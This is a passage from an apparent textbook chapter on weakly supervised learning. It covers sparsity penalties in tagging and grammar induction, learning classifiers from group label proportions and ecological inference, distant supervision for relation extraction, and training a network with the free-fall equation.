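Here i runs over the occurrences of w, q is the adjusted distribution from the E-step, and σ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a word occurs three times. With σ = 1, its contribution would be as follows:

| Tags of the three occurrences | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|
| Noun, noun, noun | 1 |
| Noun, noun, verb | 2 |
| Noun, verb, adjective | 3 |
| Each equally likely to be a noun or a verb | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

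Once one occurrence of a word has a certain tag, giving other occurrences the same tag does not increase the penalty. The last row shows that the penalty discourages tags that only a few occurrences support, but does not reward confidence. A model that gives every word the same tag also has the lowest possible penalty, so the penalty alone would be useless. Likelihood excludes this solution, because with only one tag the HMM could not use the neighboring words for prediction.

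The usual alternative was a prior on the model's parameters, like Johnson's. But an HMM's parameters are the probabilities of words given a tag, so a sparse prior on them favors tags that generate few words, even though the noun tag should generate thousands. The number of tags per word is the quantity that should be small. Johnson had argued that the prior captures this indirectly, because the number of nonzero word probabilities is lowest when each word has only one tag.

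Ganchev and colleagues compared the penalty with the prior on English, Portuguese and Bulgarian text. Both brought the sum of maxima per word close to its value in an HMM trained on labels. In all three languages, the states found with the penalty were the most informative about the correct tags, while those found with the prior were often less informative than those found with EM. A low number of tags per word is thus necessary for a good tagger but not sufficient.

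The penalty also gave the lowest error under many-to-one scoring. Under one-to-one scoring it beat EM, but not always the prior. The penalty tended to spread nouns over four states, while the prior tended to produce a few large states, a pattern that suits one-to-one scoring. Ganchev and colleagues reported results for the best-performing settings of both methods, so labels affected the comparison, although the strength of the penalty made little difference.

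### Limiting the relations in a grammar

Gillenwater and colleagues applied the same idea to the DMV. For each pair of parent and child tags, they took the highest probability the pair reaches anywhere in the corpus. They then penalized the sum of these values, so a grammar with fewer kinds of relation has a lower penalty. A sparse prior would instead limit how many kinds of child each parent can have, which does not suit real grammars, because verbs take many kinds of child and some tags take none.

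The table gives the percentage of words with the correct parent in English test sentences of up to ten words. The extended models track more of the dependents a word already has.

| Training | Basic DMV | Best extended model |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 45.8 | 55.3 |
| Sparse prior on parameters | 46.4 | 53.6 |
| Penalty on pairs of tags | 62.0 | 64.5 |

Of the 60 combinations of model and penalty that they tried, 59 beat the best result with the prior.

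Part of the improvement came from determiners, which EM often made the parents of nouns. In English, its most common error was attaching a noun to a determiner instead of a verb, which happened 129 times in the test sentences. In a language with only two kinds of sentence, "noun verb" and "determiner noun verb", a grammar needs three relations if nouns depend on determiners (determiner on verb, noun on determiner, and noun on verb for sentences without a determiner), but only two if determiners depend on nouns. The penalty therefore favors the correct direction, and with it this error was no longer among the 15 most common.

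Other errors come from conventions that cannot be learned from any amount of unlabeled text. The English treebank makes a modal verb such as "can" the parent of the main verb, while some other treebanks do the opposite, and linguists have good arguments for both. The model trained with the penalty made the main verb the parent, which accounted for 50 of its errors. Labels are needed to specify which convention to follow, even if the model's structure is reasonable.

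Gillenwater and colleagues also used labels to set the strength of the penalty. They chose it by accuracy on the English test sentences, because the objective on held-out text did not indicate which strength was best. With the English setting, they improved on EM by an average of 6.5 points across the 12 languages in their study, and by at least one point in nine of them. Most of the resulting grammars had fewer relations than grammars learned from correct trees, so the best setting was not the most realistic one.

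### Rules from linguists and neural grammars

The sparsity penalty limits how many relations a grammar has without naming any of them. A linguist can be more specific by giving expected frequencies for particular parent–child relations, which Druck, Mann and McCallum used to train their parser. Even with the shortest list of relations, the parser was more accurate than two well-known unsupervised methods. The expected frequencies specify which tag should be the parent, so they break symmetries that a penalty on the number of relations cannot.

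Frequencies differ between languages, but some relations are common to many of them. Naseem, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Using Universal Linguistic Knowledge to Guide Grammar Induction*, wrote 13 such relations as rules, for example that a verb can be the parent of a noun and a noun can be the parent of an adjective. They used posterior regularization to require that, in expectation, at least 80% of the relations in the parsed text match one of the rules. They used the same rules for several languages. The rules don't specify which noun belongs to which verb, so the model still has to learn this from the text.

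More recent grammar induction uses neural networks. In *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019) used a network to compute the rule probabilities of a PCFG instead of storing a separate number for each rule. Maximizing likelihood produced much better trees with the network than with separate numbers. Since the objective was the same, the improvement came from how the network represents the rules and how this affects training.

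Likelihood remains a poor way to choose among such grammars. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, found only a weak correlation between likelihood and parsing accuracy in neural PCFGs. Their measure of how much of a sentence's meaning its phrases convey correlated more strongly with accuracy, and training on it instead of likelihood produced better parsers in the four languages they tested.

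## Learning individual labels from group proportions

Learning from label proportions means training a classifier for individuals when the analyst has data about each person but sees only the share of positive labels in each group. For example, an election office publishes the vote shares in each district but not how each person voted. A hospital may release only the number of positive tests per clinic, and web browsers that restrict tracking may tell an advertising company how many of the people who clicked on an ad bought something, but not which ones. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, explain that advertisers need a model of individuals rather than group averages because their bids for ad space depend on the chance that a particular user will buy.

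Each known class proportion in a group is an expectation constraint. The proportions of several different groups can link inputs to classes, which the single overall proportion in label regularization cannot do.

### Two groups and two unknown averages

Suppose we know how many hours of television each voter in two districts watches per day. The average is 2.6 hours in district A, where 80% voted for a certain party, and 1.4 hours in district B, where 20% did. Assume that the party's supporters watch the same amount on average in both districts, and that the same is true of other voters. If s is the supporters' average and o is the other voters' average, then

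0.8s + 0.2o = 2.6

0.2s + 0.8o = 1.4

and the solution is s = 3.0 and o = 1.0. We have found how the two classes differ without knowing anyone's vote.

For any shares f_A and f_B and district averages m_A and m_B, the solution for supporters is

s = ((1 − f_B)m_A − (1 − f_A)m_B) / (f_A − f_B)

Because the formula divides by the difference between the shares, similar shares amplify errors in the district averages. If a small sample gives 2.7 instead of 2.6 for district A, s changes from 3.0 to 3.13. With shares of 55% and 45%, the same class averages would give district averages of 2.1 and 1.9, and the same error of 0.1 in district A would change s from 3.0 to 3.55. If both shares are 50%, the two equations are identical and require only that s + o = 4, so the class averages could be 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2, for example.

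### The mean-map estimator

Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions*, turned this calculation into a method for training classifiers with many features and classes. It works because logistic regression uses the labels only through an average. With one feature x, a weight θ and labels y of +1 or −1, the log-likelihood is

θ Σ yᵢxᵢ − Σ log(exp(θxᵢ) + exp(−θxᵢ))

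Only the first sum contains labels. Divided by the number of examples, it is approximately θ(ρs − (1 − ρ)o), where ρ is the share of positives in the population to be classified. If half of the voters are supporters, the quantity in brackets is 0.5 × 3.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0. The mean-map estimator therefore has four steps:

1. Average the features in each group.
2. Solve for the average features of each class. In matrix form, the solution is (πᵀπ)⁻¹πᵀM, where M contains the group averages and each row of π contains the class shares in one group.
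3. Weight the class averages by the class shares in the population to be classified, which gives an estimate of the term that contains labels.
4. Fit the classifier with this estimate and a penalty on large weights.

The equations have a single solution only if there are at least as many groups as classes and the class proportions differ enough between groups. Quadrianto and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks with more data at the same rate as with individual labels, up to a constant that depends on the proportions. They saw this as a privacy warning, since publishing only summaries may not keep individual information secret.

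In most of Quadrianto and colleagues' experiments, one group contained a single class and the other a mixture of two. A group with a single class amounts to a set of labeled examples, so these tests were easier than learning from vote shares. The estimator's error on a breast cancer data set was 5.3%, compared with 34.5% for always predicting the more common class. On a harder data set called bupa, its error was 48.5%, barely better than that baseline's 49.7%. On a three-class DNA data set, the error was 14.8% when two of the three groups each contained a single class and 31.3% when all three were mixed. Quadrianto and colleagues tuned the method with an estimated likelihood, which required no individual labels.

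### Matching the average prediction

A common alternative, called proportion matching, trains a classifier so that its average prediction in each group equals the known share. Versions from 2010 and 2013 used support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. The margin helps select among the labelings that match the shares. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, note that this approach is limited to models that are linear in some set of features. For a neural network, the loss can be the sum of the mismatches over all groups.

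Matching the shares can leave several wrong models. Suppose every group contains one picture of a cat and one of a dog, so the share of cats is always 50%. Three models match it perfectly:

- One recognizes cats and dogs correctly.
- One calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat.
- One gives every picture a 50% probability of being a cat.

In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) get more information from the same shares by also matching statistics for pairs and larger sets of group members. In a group with one cat and one dog, the share of pairs in which both pictures show cats is zero. The undecided model predicts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so this statistic rules it out. The model that swaps cats and dogs still matches, and ruling it out requires groups with other shares. Ma and colleagues prove that adding statistics for larger sets never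 makes more models optimal, and that the best possible classifier remains optimal.

Similarity between examples can also help to select a model. In *From Group to Individual Labels using Deep Features* (2015), Kotzias, Denil and colleagues trained a classifier for the sentiment of single sentences, using only the positive or negative label of each whole review. With pᵢ as the predicted probability that sentence i is positive, their loss has the form

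Σ similarity(i, j) · (pᵢ − pⱼ)² + λ Σ (average p in a review − the review's label)²

where the first sum covers pairs of sentences and the second covers reviews. The review's label is only a rough substitute for a proportion, because a favorable review can contain complaints. Taken alone, the second sum would favor calling every sentence in a favorable review positive. The first sum works against this by pulling a complaint toward similar sentences, most of which come from unfavorable reviews. A neural network supplied the measure of similarity. To evaluate the classifier, they used 1,000 hand-labeled sentences from each of Amazon, IMDb and Yelp. These sentences were all clearly positive or negative, which made the test easier than classifying every sentence in a review.

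### Unbiased losses and the size of groups

If chance alone determines who is in which group, we can estimate the loss on individual labels without bias. For a label y of 0 or 1, any loss equals

loss(0) + y · D

where D is the loss if the label is 1 minus the loss if it is 0. We can compute loss(0) and D for every person without knowing y, so the only unknown is the average of y · D. This average equals the product of the averages of y and D, plus their covariance. Applebaum and colleagues estimate the covariance by multiplying two quantities for each group: how far its share of positives is from the overall share, and how far its total of D is from the expected total. In random groups, one person's D is unrelated to the other members' labels, so those products cancel on average and only the covariance remains.

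An earlier unbiased method became noisier as groups grew. With n people in groups of k, the upper bound on its excess loss was proportional to k/√n. Busa-Fekete and colleagues improved this bound to √(k/n) for squared error, and Applebaum and colleagues extended the result to many other losses. With individual labels, the bound is proportional to 1/√n. Since n/k is the number of groups, the total for one group is about as useful as one individual label, whatever the group's size. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also proved that in some problems every method needs an amount of data at least proportional to k.

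These guarantees did not extend to the neural networks that Ma and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They formed groups either at random or from similar images. The table shows the percentage of individual test images that the networks classified correctly.

| Method and grouping | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
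| Proportion matching, random | 93.5 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 60.0 |
| Moment matching, random | 94.0 | 92.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
| Unbiased loss, random | 45.4 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 27.2 |
| Proportion matching, similar images | 93.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| Moment matching, similar images | 94.0 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 75.2 |

Moment matching is Ma and colleagues' own method, and the unbiased loss is Applebaum and colleagues'. The loss itself cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it can be on a finite sample. Training a flexible network can then push the estimate further down without making the network more accurate. With groups of similar images, the network trained on the unbiased loss assigned every image the same class and was correct about 11% of the time.

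Class shares also vary less across larger random groups. If 10% of all images show cats, the share of cats has a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points in random groups of 16 and 2.7 points in groups of 128. Groups of similar images differ more in their shares, which probably explains why they gave better results at the largest size. The table gives each run's best accuracy on the test set, so the choice of when to stop training relied on individual labels.

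Even with unlimited data, finding a model that matches the shares can take too much computation. One example is learning a rule of the form "positive if any of these features is present". With individual labels, one can find such a rule by discarding every feature that occurs in a negative example. If the examples come in pairs with one positive each, we don't know which example is negative. *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions* (Guruswami and Saket, 2024) proves that, even when groups have at most two examples and some rule of this form matches every share, finding one that matches even 1% of the groups is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for all cases is therefore unlikely to exist. However, an efficient algorithm can match 40% of the groups by using a different kind of model, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

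*On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) gives a similar result for parity rules, which depend on whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. These rules are easy to learn from individual labels, but learning them from proportions is at least as hard as learning them from randomly corrupted labels, a problem researchers believe is intractable. Such proofs concern the worst case, so training may still work on photographs or voter data.

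### Separating particle collisions from mixed samples

Physicists cannot label individual collisions recorded at the Large Hadron Collider, because quantum mechanics does not assign each one to a single underlying process. They usually train classifiers on simulated collisions, but the simulations are imperfect. Theory can sometimes predict the proportion of each class in a sample more reliably than the detailed features of that class. *Weakly Supervised Classification in High Energy Physics* (2017) therefore used class proportions to distinguish particle sprays produced by quarks from those produced by gluons.

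Cohen, Freytsis and Ostdiek (2017), in *(Machine) Learning to Do More with Less*, tested the idea on two artificial samples of 200,000 events each. Signal events made up 40% of one sample and 70% of the other, and the rest were background. Cohen and colleagues chose the three features so that ordinary clustering would not find these two classes. They then labeled every event with its sample's signal proportion, 0.4 or 0.7, and trained a small network on both samples together.

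This works because the network learns which sample an event resembles more. Let r be the number of times more common an event's features are among signal than among background. The same features are then

(0.7r + 0.3) / (0.4r + 0.6)

times as common in the 70% sample as in the 40% sample. This ratio rises steadily with r, from 0.5 for features that only background has toward 1.75 for features that only signal has. Sorting events by their resemblance to the 70% sample thus also sorts them by how likely they are to be signal.

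The network trained on proportions ranked a random signal event above a random background event 97.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a network trained on individual labels. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that kept only 40% of the signal. There, the network trained on individual labels let through about 0.04% of the background, while the one trained on proportions let through 0.1% to 0.2%.

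The proportions did not have to be correct. Cohen and colleagues replaced the value 0.7 with values from 0 to 1 and saw little change in performance, except at 0.4, where both samples had the same value and the network output about 0.4 for every event. Values below 0.4 reversed the ranking, so signal events received the lowest scores. Ranking events therefore requires only knowing which sample contains more signal, although turning the scores into probabilities requires accurate proportions. *Classification without labels* (2017) describes a method of the same name that uses no proportions. The network learns to tell the two samples apart, as *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning in particle physics* (2024) describes it.

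In a more realistic test, Cohen and colleagues simulated hypothetical particles called gluinos and a common background process. They mixed the events into samples with 47% and 84% signal. With thresholds that let through 1% of the background, the network trained on individual labels and the one trained on proportions both kept more than 99.9% of the signal. They then swapped the labels of the 15% of signal events that looked most like background and the 10% of background events that looked most like signal. This lowered the ranking score of the network trained on individual labels by 4.1% but hardly affected the other network.

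In these tests, the researchers divided the events at random, so each class had the same features in both samples. Real samples might instead come from different ranges of particle momentum, and Cohen and colleagues caution that the features of each class must stay the same across samples.

### When the classes differ between groups

The same assumption is the main weakness of inferring individual behavior from election results. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) notes that researchers have known since a 1950 paper by Robinson that relationships between group averages may not hold for individuals. Inferring the wrong individual relationship from group data is called the ecological fallacy.

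In the television example, we assumed that supporters watch the same amount in both districts. The following averages fit the published figures equally well:

| | District A (80% supporters) | District B (20% supporters) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 2.5 hours | 1.0 hours |
| Other voters | 3.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Everyone | 2.6 hours | 1.4 hours |

Here supporters watch half an hour less than other voters in each district, but the equations still give 3.0 hours for supporters and 1.0 for others. A classifier based on that solution would predict support for the people in each district who are less likely to be supporters.

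Data from more districts may not reveal the mistake. Suppose that in a district with a share f of supporters, supporters watch 0.5 + 2.5f hours and other voters watch half an hour more. The district's average is then 1 + 2f, the same as if supporters everywhere watched 3 hours and others watched 1 hour. A model that wrongly assumed those fixed hours would still satisfy the constraints perfectly in every district.

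*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) points out that group data cannot determine the individual relationship without further assumptions, and shows how information about the groups can make those assumptions more plausible. In the example, we might compare districts with similar incomes and ages, because their supporters are more likely to have similar viewing habits.

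A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of possible answers. If 80% of a district's voters chose a party and 60% own their homes, at least 40% of voters must be both supporters and homeowners. The party's share among homeowners is therefore between 67% and 100%. If both figures were 50%, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) narrows such ranges with assumptions about the direction of a relationship, which are easier to defend than assumptions about its exact size.

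Unlike Quadrianto and colleagues, Ma and colleagues allow the features of a class to vary between groups, but they assume that the group provides no further information about the label once an individual's features are known. This is reasonable for photographs, since a picture of a cat shows a cat in any group, but less so for voters, because two people with the same recorded features may vote differently in different districts. We therefore can't learn much about the risk of an ecological fallacy from good results on CIFAR-10.

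Their experiment with blood cells is closer to a real application. They grouped images of 13 kinds of cell by patient and trained on the proportion of each kind in each group. Moment matching classified 93.9% of the test cells correctly, compared with 77.4% for proportion matching. The gap was wider when every kind of cell counted equally, with F1 scores of 69.8 and 29.1 out of 100. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved traits of a patient may affect many of that patient's cells, and they have not proved that their method finds the right classifier in such cases. As on CIFAR-10, they used the labeled test data to choose the best version of each model.

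## Learning relations between entities from a knowledge base

Suppose a database records that the singer Ana Reis was born in Porto, and a newspaper contains two sentences that name both the singer and the city:

- "Ana Reis was born in Porto."
- "Ana Reis performed in Porto in May."

Distant supervision treats both sentences as examples of how writers state a birthplace. A program can then learn relation extraction, the task of finding such facts in text, without anyone labeling sentences. The method is in effect a labeling function that looks up its answers in a database. As with label proportions, the supervision applies to a group, here all the sentences that name a given pair of entities, but the database does not record what share of those sentences state the fact.

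### Matching Freebase to Wikipedia

Craven and Kumlien introduced the idea in 1999 with a database of yeast proteins. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, applied it to general knowledge. They used Freebase, a public database that took many of its facts from tables in Wikipedia. After filtering, they had 1.8 million facts, covering 102 relations and 940,000 entities such as people, places and films. The text came from 1.2 million Wikipedia articles, two thirds of them for training and the rest for testing. Their system works as follows:

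1. Find the names in each sentence with a named-entity tagger.
2. If Freebase links two names in a sentence, record features of the sentence. One kind of feature combines the words between the names, up to two words on either side, the parts of speech and the types of the two entities. Another kind replaces the words between the names with the path that connects them in a dependency parse.
3. Pool the features from all sentences that name the same pair.
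4. Invent negative examples by sampling 1% of the pairs that Freebase does not link, and label them "unrelated".
5. Train a logistic regression classifier to predict the relation from the pooled features.
6. Pool the features of each pair in the test articles in the same way, and rank the predicted facts by the classifier's confidence.

Combining sentences about the same two entities helps because a single sentence is often ambiguous. In "Steven Spielberg's film Saving Private Ryan", Spielberg could be the film's writer or producer. "Saving Private Ryan, directed by Steven Spielberg" does not identify Saving Private Ryan as a film, and people also direct organizations. Together, the two phrases indicate that Spielberg is the film's director.

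The system extracted 10,000 facts that were not in Freebase, with a reported precision of 67.6%. Paid online workers judged samples from only the ten relations it predicted most often. Among the 1,000 most confident predictions for each relation, 91% of the birthplaces were correct, but only 46% of the film directors were. "Without labeled data" means that no one labeled sentences with relations. The system still depended on the people who compiled Freebase and on a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Penn Treebank.

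### At least one sentence

Mintz and colleagues knew that individual sentences could be misleading and relied on the volume of data to compensate. In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) measured how often a sentence names two related entities without stating their relation. For each of three relations, they checked 100 matches between Freebase and Wikipedia and 100 between Freebase and the *New York Times*.

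| Relation | *New York Times* | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 38% | 20% |
| Place of birth | 35% | 20% |
| One place contains another | 20% | 10% |

The average for the newspaper is 31%. Riedel and colleagues give 13% for Wikipedia, although the three figures in their table average 17%. Wikipedia articles state basic facts about their subjects, while a news story may name a person and a country only because the person took part in an event there.

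The problem may be worse than these samples suggest. Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations*, checked matches from the same newspaper and found that only 12% of those for place of birth stated the birthplace. The figure was 41% for nationality and 51% for one place containing another.

Riedel and colleagues therefore replaced the original assumption with the weaker constraint that, if the database links two entities, at least one sentence naming both expresses the relation. This constraint has the same form as the rule that every sentence contains at least one verb, but it applies to a group of sentences rather than to the words in one sentence.

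In their example, Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners. One article says he founded the firm, and another calls him "a managing director". Suppose a model initially gives these sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 of expressing the "founded" relation, independently of each other. The probability that neither does is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Ruling out this case raises the two probabilities to 0.94 and 0.16, whereas the original assumption would set both to 1.

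A model can satisfy the constraint by marking every sentence about a linked pair, which brings back the original assumption. Riedel and colleagues' training objective discourages this by using the unlinked pairs. The model gains 1 point for each linked pair if it marks at least one of the pair's sentences, and loses 1 point if it marks none. It also loses a point for every sentence it marks about an unlinked pair. A phrase such as "performed in" occurs with many pairs that have no birthplace link, so the model would lose many points by treating it as a statement of birth. If the phrase occurred only with pairs that have a birthplace link, no amount of this data could show that it means something else.

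Their training procedure, which they describe as a form of constraint-driven learning, repeatedly changes its guess about an entity pair's relation and sentences. When the model ranks the guess with fewer points above the other, the procedure adjusts the model's weights.

Two annotators judged each model's 1,000 most confident predictions on *New York Times* articles from 2007. Precision was 87% under the original assumption and 91% under the at-least-one constraint, so the error rate fell from 13% to 9%. For company founders, precision among the top 100 predictions rose from 45% to 72%, largely because the model relied less on phrases such as "director of".

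It still made some of these mistakes, because the constraint cannot help when a pair occurs in only one sentence. If the only sentence calls McNamee a managing director, the constraint forces the model to read it as expressing the founding. *Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction* (Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 46.4% of the linked pairs in Riedel and colleagues' training data occurred in more than one sentence, so the two assumptions are identical for the rest.

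### Several relations for one pair

Riedel and colleagues' model allows only one relation per pair of entities, so it can't represent that Steve Jobs both founded Apple and ran it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 18.3% of the Freebase facts that matched sentences in the 2007 articles involved a pair with more than one relation. Their model, MultiR, assigns each sentence one relation or "none", and a relation holds for the pair if it is assigned to at least one sentence.

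Let xᵢ be the sentences that name pair i, yᵢ the set of relations that Freebase lists for it, and z a labeling of the sentences. Training aims to find the weights θ that maximize

Πᵢ Σ_z p(yᵢ, z | xᵢ; θ)

where the probability is zero unless the labels in z produce exactly the relations in yᵢ. If Freebase lists "founded" and "chief executive of" for a pair with three sentences, 12 of the 27 ways to assign these two relations or "none" meet this condition. The database does not distinguish between the 12. The model has to choose using phrases that also occur with other pairs.

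Because the exact objective is hard to maximize, MultiR uses an approximation:

1. Find the most probable labeling of a pair's sentences without looking at Freebase.
2. If it produces the wrong set of relations, find a highly probable labeling that produces the right set.
3. Add the features of the new labeling to the weights and subtract those of the old one.

In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 sentences, MultiR had 72.4% precision and 51.9% recall, for an F1 score of 60.5. The recall may be an overestimate, because the sample included only sentences that matched Freebase or from which one of the tested systems had extracted a relation. When Hoffmann and colleagues turned each relation between a pair of entities into a separate training example, so that the examples contradicted one another, the F1 score fell to 40.3.

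MultiR uses a fixed rule to combine sentences. Surdeanu and colleagues replaced that rule with a trained classifier for each relation. Their model, MIML-RE, can learn that some relations often occur together and others exclude each other. A version limited to the at-least-one rule correctly predicted that Mexico City is an administrative division of Mexico, but also wrongly predicted that the city contains the country. The full model had learned that these two relations are incompatible and did not predict the second.

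Training for MIML-RE used hard EM and started from a classifier that treated every matching sentence as a correct example. This worked better than starting from random labels, so that assumption still helped determine the final model. The table gives results for entity pairs with at least ten sentences, scored against Freebase. Only 90 of these pairs had a known relation. The baseline in the first row is an improved version of Mintz and colleagues' method that classifies each sentence separately.

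| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence as an example | 43.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| MultiR | 48.6 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| MIML-RE, at-least-one rule only | 56.1 | 32.5 | 41.1 |
| MIML-RE | 64.8 | 31.6 | 42.6 |

On the full test sets, MIML-RE's best F1 score was higher than the baseline's by about 1 point on the *New York Times* and 3 points on a second collection. Better use of individual sentences had already provided much of the benefit.

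### True facts missing from the database

The at-least-one constraint deals with sentences that do not express a listed fact, but not with true facts missing from the database. If Freebase has no birthplace for a person, the program may sample that person and their birthplace as an "unrelated" pair. The classifier then learns from the sentence "She was born in Leeds" that "born in" does not indicate a birthplace.

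Mintz and colleagues expected such false negatives to have little effect on average, since most random pairs are unrelated. In their test text, 98.7% of the pairs had none of the 102 relations in Freebase, although this count includes any related pairs that Freebase lacks. The negative examples are still needed because they help keep a model from marking every sentence as expressing a relation.

Human annotators can also miss true facts. In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) found many missing from DocRED, a popular data set for extracting relations from whole documents, which annotators had built by revising a list of recommended facts. Tan and colleagues added the missing facts to 4,053 documents, and models trained and tested on the revised data scored about 13 F1 points higher. Because both the training and test data changed, this gain reflects both better training and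 fairer scoring.

### Scoring against an incomplete database

To avoid paying for human judges, researchers often hide part of the database during training and count a prediction as correct if it appears in the hidden part. Suppose a system extracts 100 facts, 90 of them true, but the database contains only 30 of the true ones. The measured precision is then 30% instead of 90%. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the ten most confident predictions that had been counted as errors because they were missing from Freebase, and found that all ten were true.

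Facts missing from the database lower a system's measured precision. Using the database as a reference can also make precision look too high, because the system gets credit for listed facts that the text does not state. For example, the writer Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna, so a system gets credit for extracting this fact from a sentence that says only that he set a story there.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, measured both problems by having four people label each of 9,744 sentences from the *New York Times* test set without seeing the Freebase labels. Of the facts Freebase had assigned to these sentences, 69.1% were correct, but the correct ones made up only 33.9% of the facts the annotators found. Freebase had the right set of relations for 47.1% of the pairs.

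These percentages cover only part of the test set. Gao and colleagues included every sentence with a relation from Freebase. Of the sentences without one, they included only the 5,000 that a trained model ranked as most likely to express a relation. Most of the sentences they left out probably express no relation, so the accuracy over all pairs should be higher than 47.1%.

The new labels also changed the ranking of the models. The table gives F1 scores for extracting facts about entity pairs. The two test sets differ in size and content, so the order of the models within each column is more informative than the difference in scores between columns.

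| Model | Scored against Freebase | Scored against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on single sentences | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| RESIDE | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| RL-DSRE | 39.5 | 55.9 |
| PCNN with attention | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| BGWA | 37.4 | 54.0 |

RESIDE came second when scored against Freebase but last when scored against human labels. Gao and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the entity types it was given as extra input. BERT, a pretrained language model, was the best overall, but its most confident predictions were less precise than those of PCNN, a convolutional network. Many of BERT's errors there were like the Schnitzler example: it predicted facts that were in Freebase but not in the text. Hiding the names from BERT made its most confident predictions more precise, but it then found fewer facts overall.

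Training with the at-least-one rule raised PCNN's score from 52.6 to 54.8 but lowered BERT's from 62.9 to 61.9. Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining already helps BERT learn from noisy examples, and that large groups of sentences make BERT harder to train.

People can correct the evaluation with less work by checking only some of the pairs. In one test, *Active Testing* (2020) reduced the distance between the estimated precision–recall curve and the curve based on human judgments from 0.55 to 0.15. Most of the improvement came from the first 100 or so pairs checked.

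### Comparison with language models

Large language models can extract relations without task-specific training. *Combining Distantly Supervised Models with In Context Learning* (Rathore, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) compares them with distantly supervised models on 538 human-labeled sentences. The table gives two F1 scores for each model, one computed over all labels together and one averaged over the relations. All the language models received definitions of the relations.

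| Method | All labels | Average over relations |
|---|---|---|
| PARE, trained by distant supervision | 42 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 31 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on distant labels | 60 | 44 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o with PARE and retrieved examples | 63 | 60 |

GPT-4o did better than PARE without using the Freebase labels, but those labels nearly doubled the much smaller Llama model's score and raised it above GPT-4o's over all labels. GPT-4o remained well ahead when every relation counted equally, which suggests that the Freebase labels helped less with rare relations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may need the labels less.

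The last row shows Rathore and colleagues' own method. PARE proposes five relations for a sentence, and these include the correct one about 85% of the time. The method then finds a training sentence for each relation and adds these examples to the prompt, and the language model chooses among the five. Without the examples, GPT-4o scored 59 over all labels.

Distant supervision helped more in four Indian languages with little text online: Oriya, Santali, Manipuri and Tulu. GPT-4o scored an average of 31 when prompted directly. Llama reached 47 after training on distantly labeled English sentences translated into each language, with examples chosen by the new method. GPT-4o scored higher, at 56, when it was given retrieved examples and the test sentences were translated into English.

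Language models can also replace the database as the source of labels. *Towards DS-NER* (2025) tested this for named-entity recognition and found the same two kinds of noise, missing labels and wrong labels. GPT-3.5 left fewer entities unlabeled than UniNER, a model fine-tuned for the task, but UniNER made fewer mistakes in the labels it assigned. Researchers also continue to clean labels that come from databases. *DOREMI* (2026), a paper on rare relations in whole documents, cites a 2025 release of distantly supervised data sets with some of the noise removed.

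## Tracking a thrown object with the equation of free fall

A law of physics can be a more exact constraint than a rule of grammar or a known proportion. If air resistance is small, gravity changes the vertical velocity of any thrown object by 9.8 meters per second each second, whatever its mass. Stewart and Ermon used this law to train a network to find the height of a thrown pillow in video frames. In two further experiments, the constraints allowed more wrong models, so Stewart and Ermon had to add terms to the loss to exclude those models.

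### Fitting a parabola to the network's outputs

Stewart and Ermon filmed 65 throws with a laptop webcam in a fixed position, at ten frames per second, which gave 602 images. The network takes one image, reduced to 56 × 56 pixels, and outputs one number. During training, they applied it separately to five consecutive frames of a throw and compared the five numbers with the equation

yᵢ = y₀ + v₀(iΔt) + a(iΔt)²

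where Δt is 0.1 seconds and a is −9.8. The starting height y₀ and velocity v₀ differ from throw to throw, and nobody measures them. The program instead finds the closest parabola with the right curvature:

1. Subtract the gravity term a(iΔt)² from each output.
2. Fit a straight line to the results by least squares. Its intercept and slope are estimates of y₀ and v₀.
3. Add the gravity terms back.

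In matrix form, this projection is

ŷ = **a** + A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(f(x) − **a**)

where **a** contains the gravity terms and row i of A is (iΔt, 1). The loss is the total distance between the outputs and the parabola:

Σ |ŷᵢ − f(x)ᵢ|

The target ŷ comes from the network's own outputs, so the loss contains no labels. Since the line has two free parameters, each set of five outputs has to meet three conditions to lie on the line.

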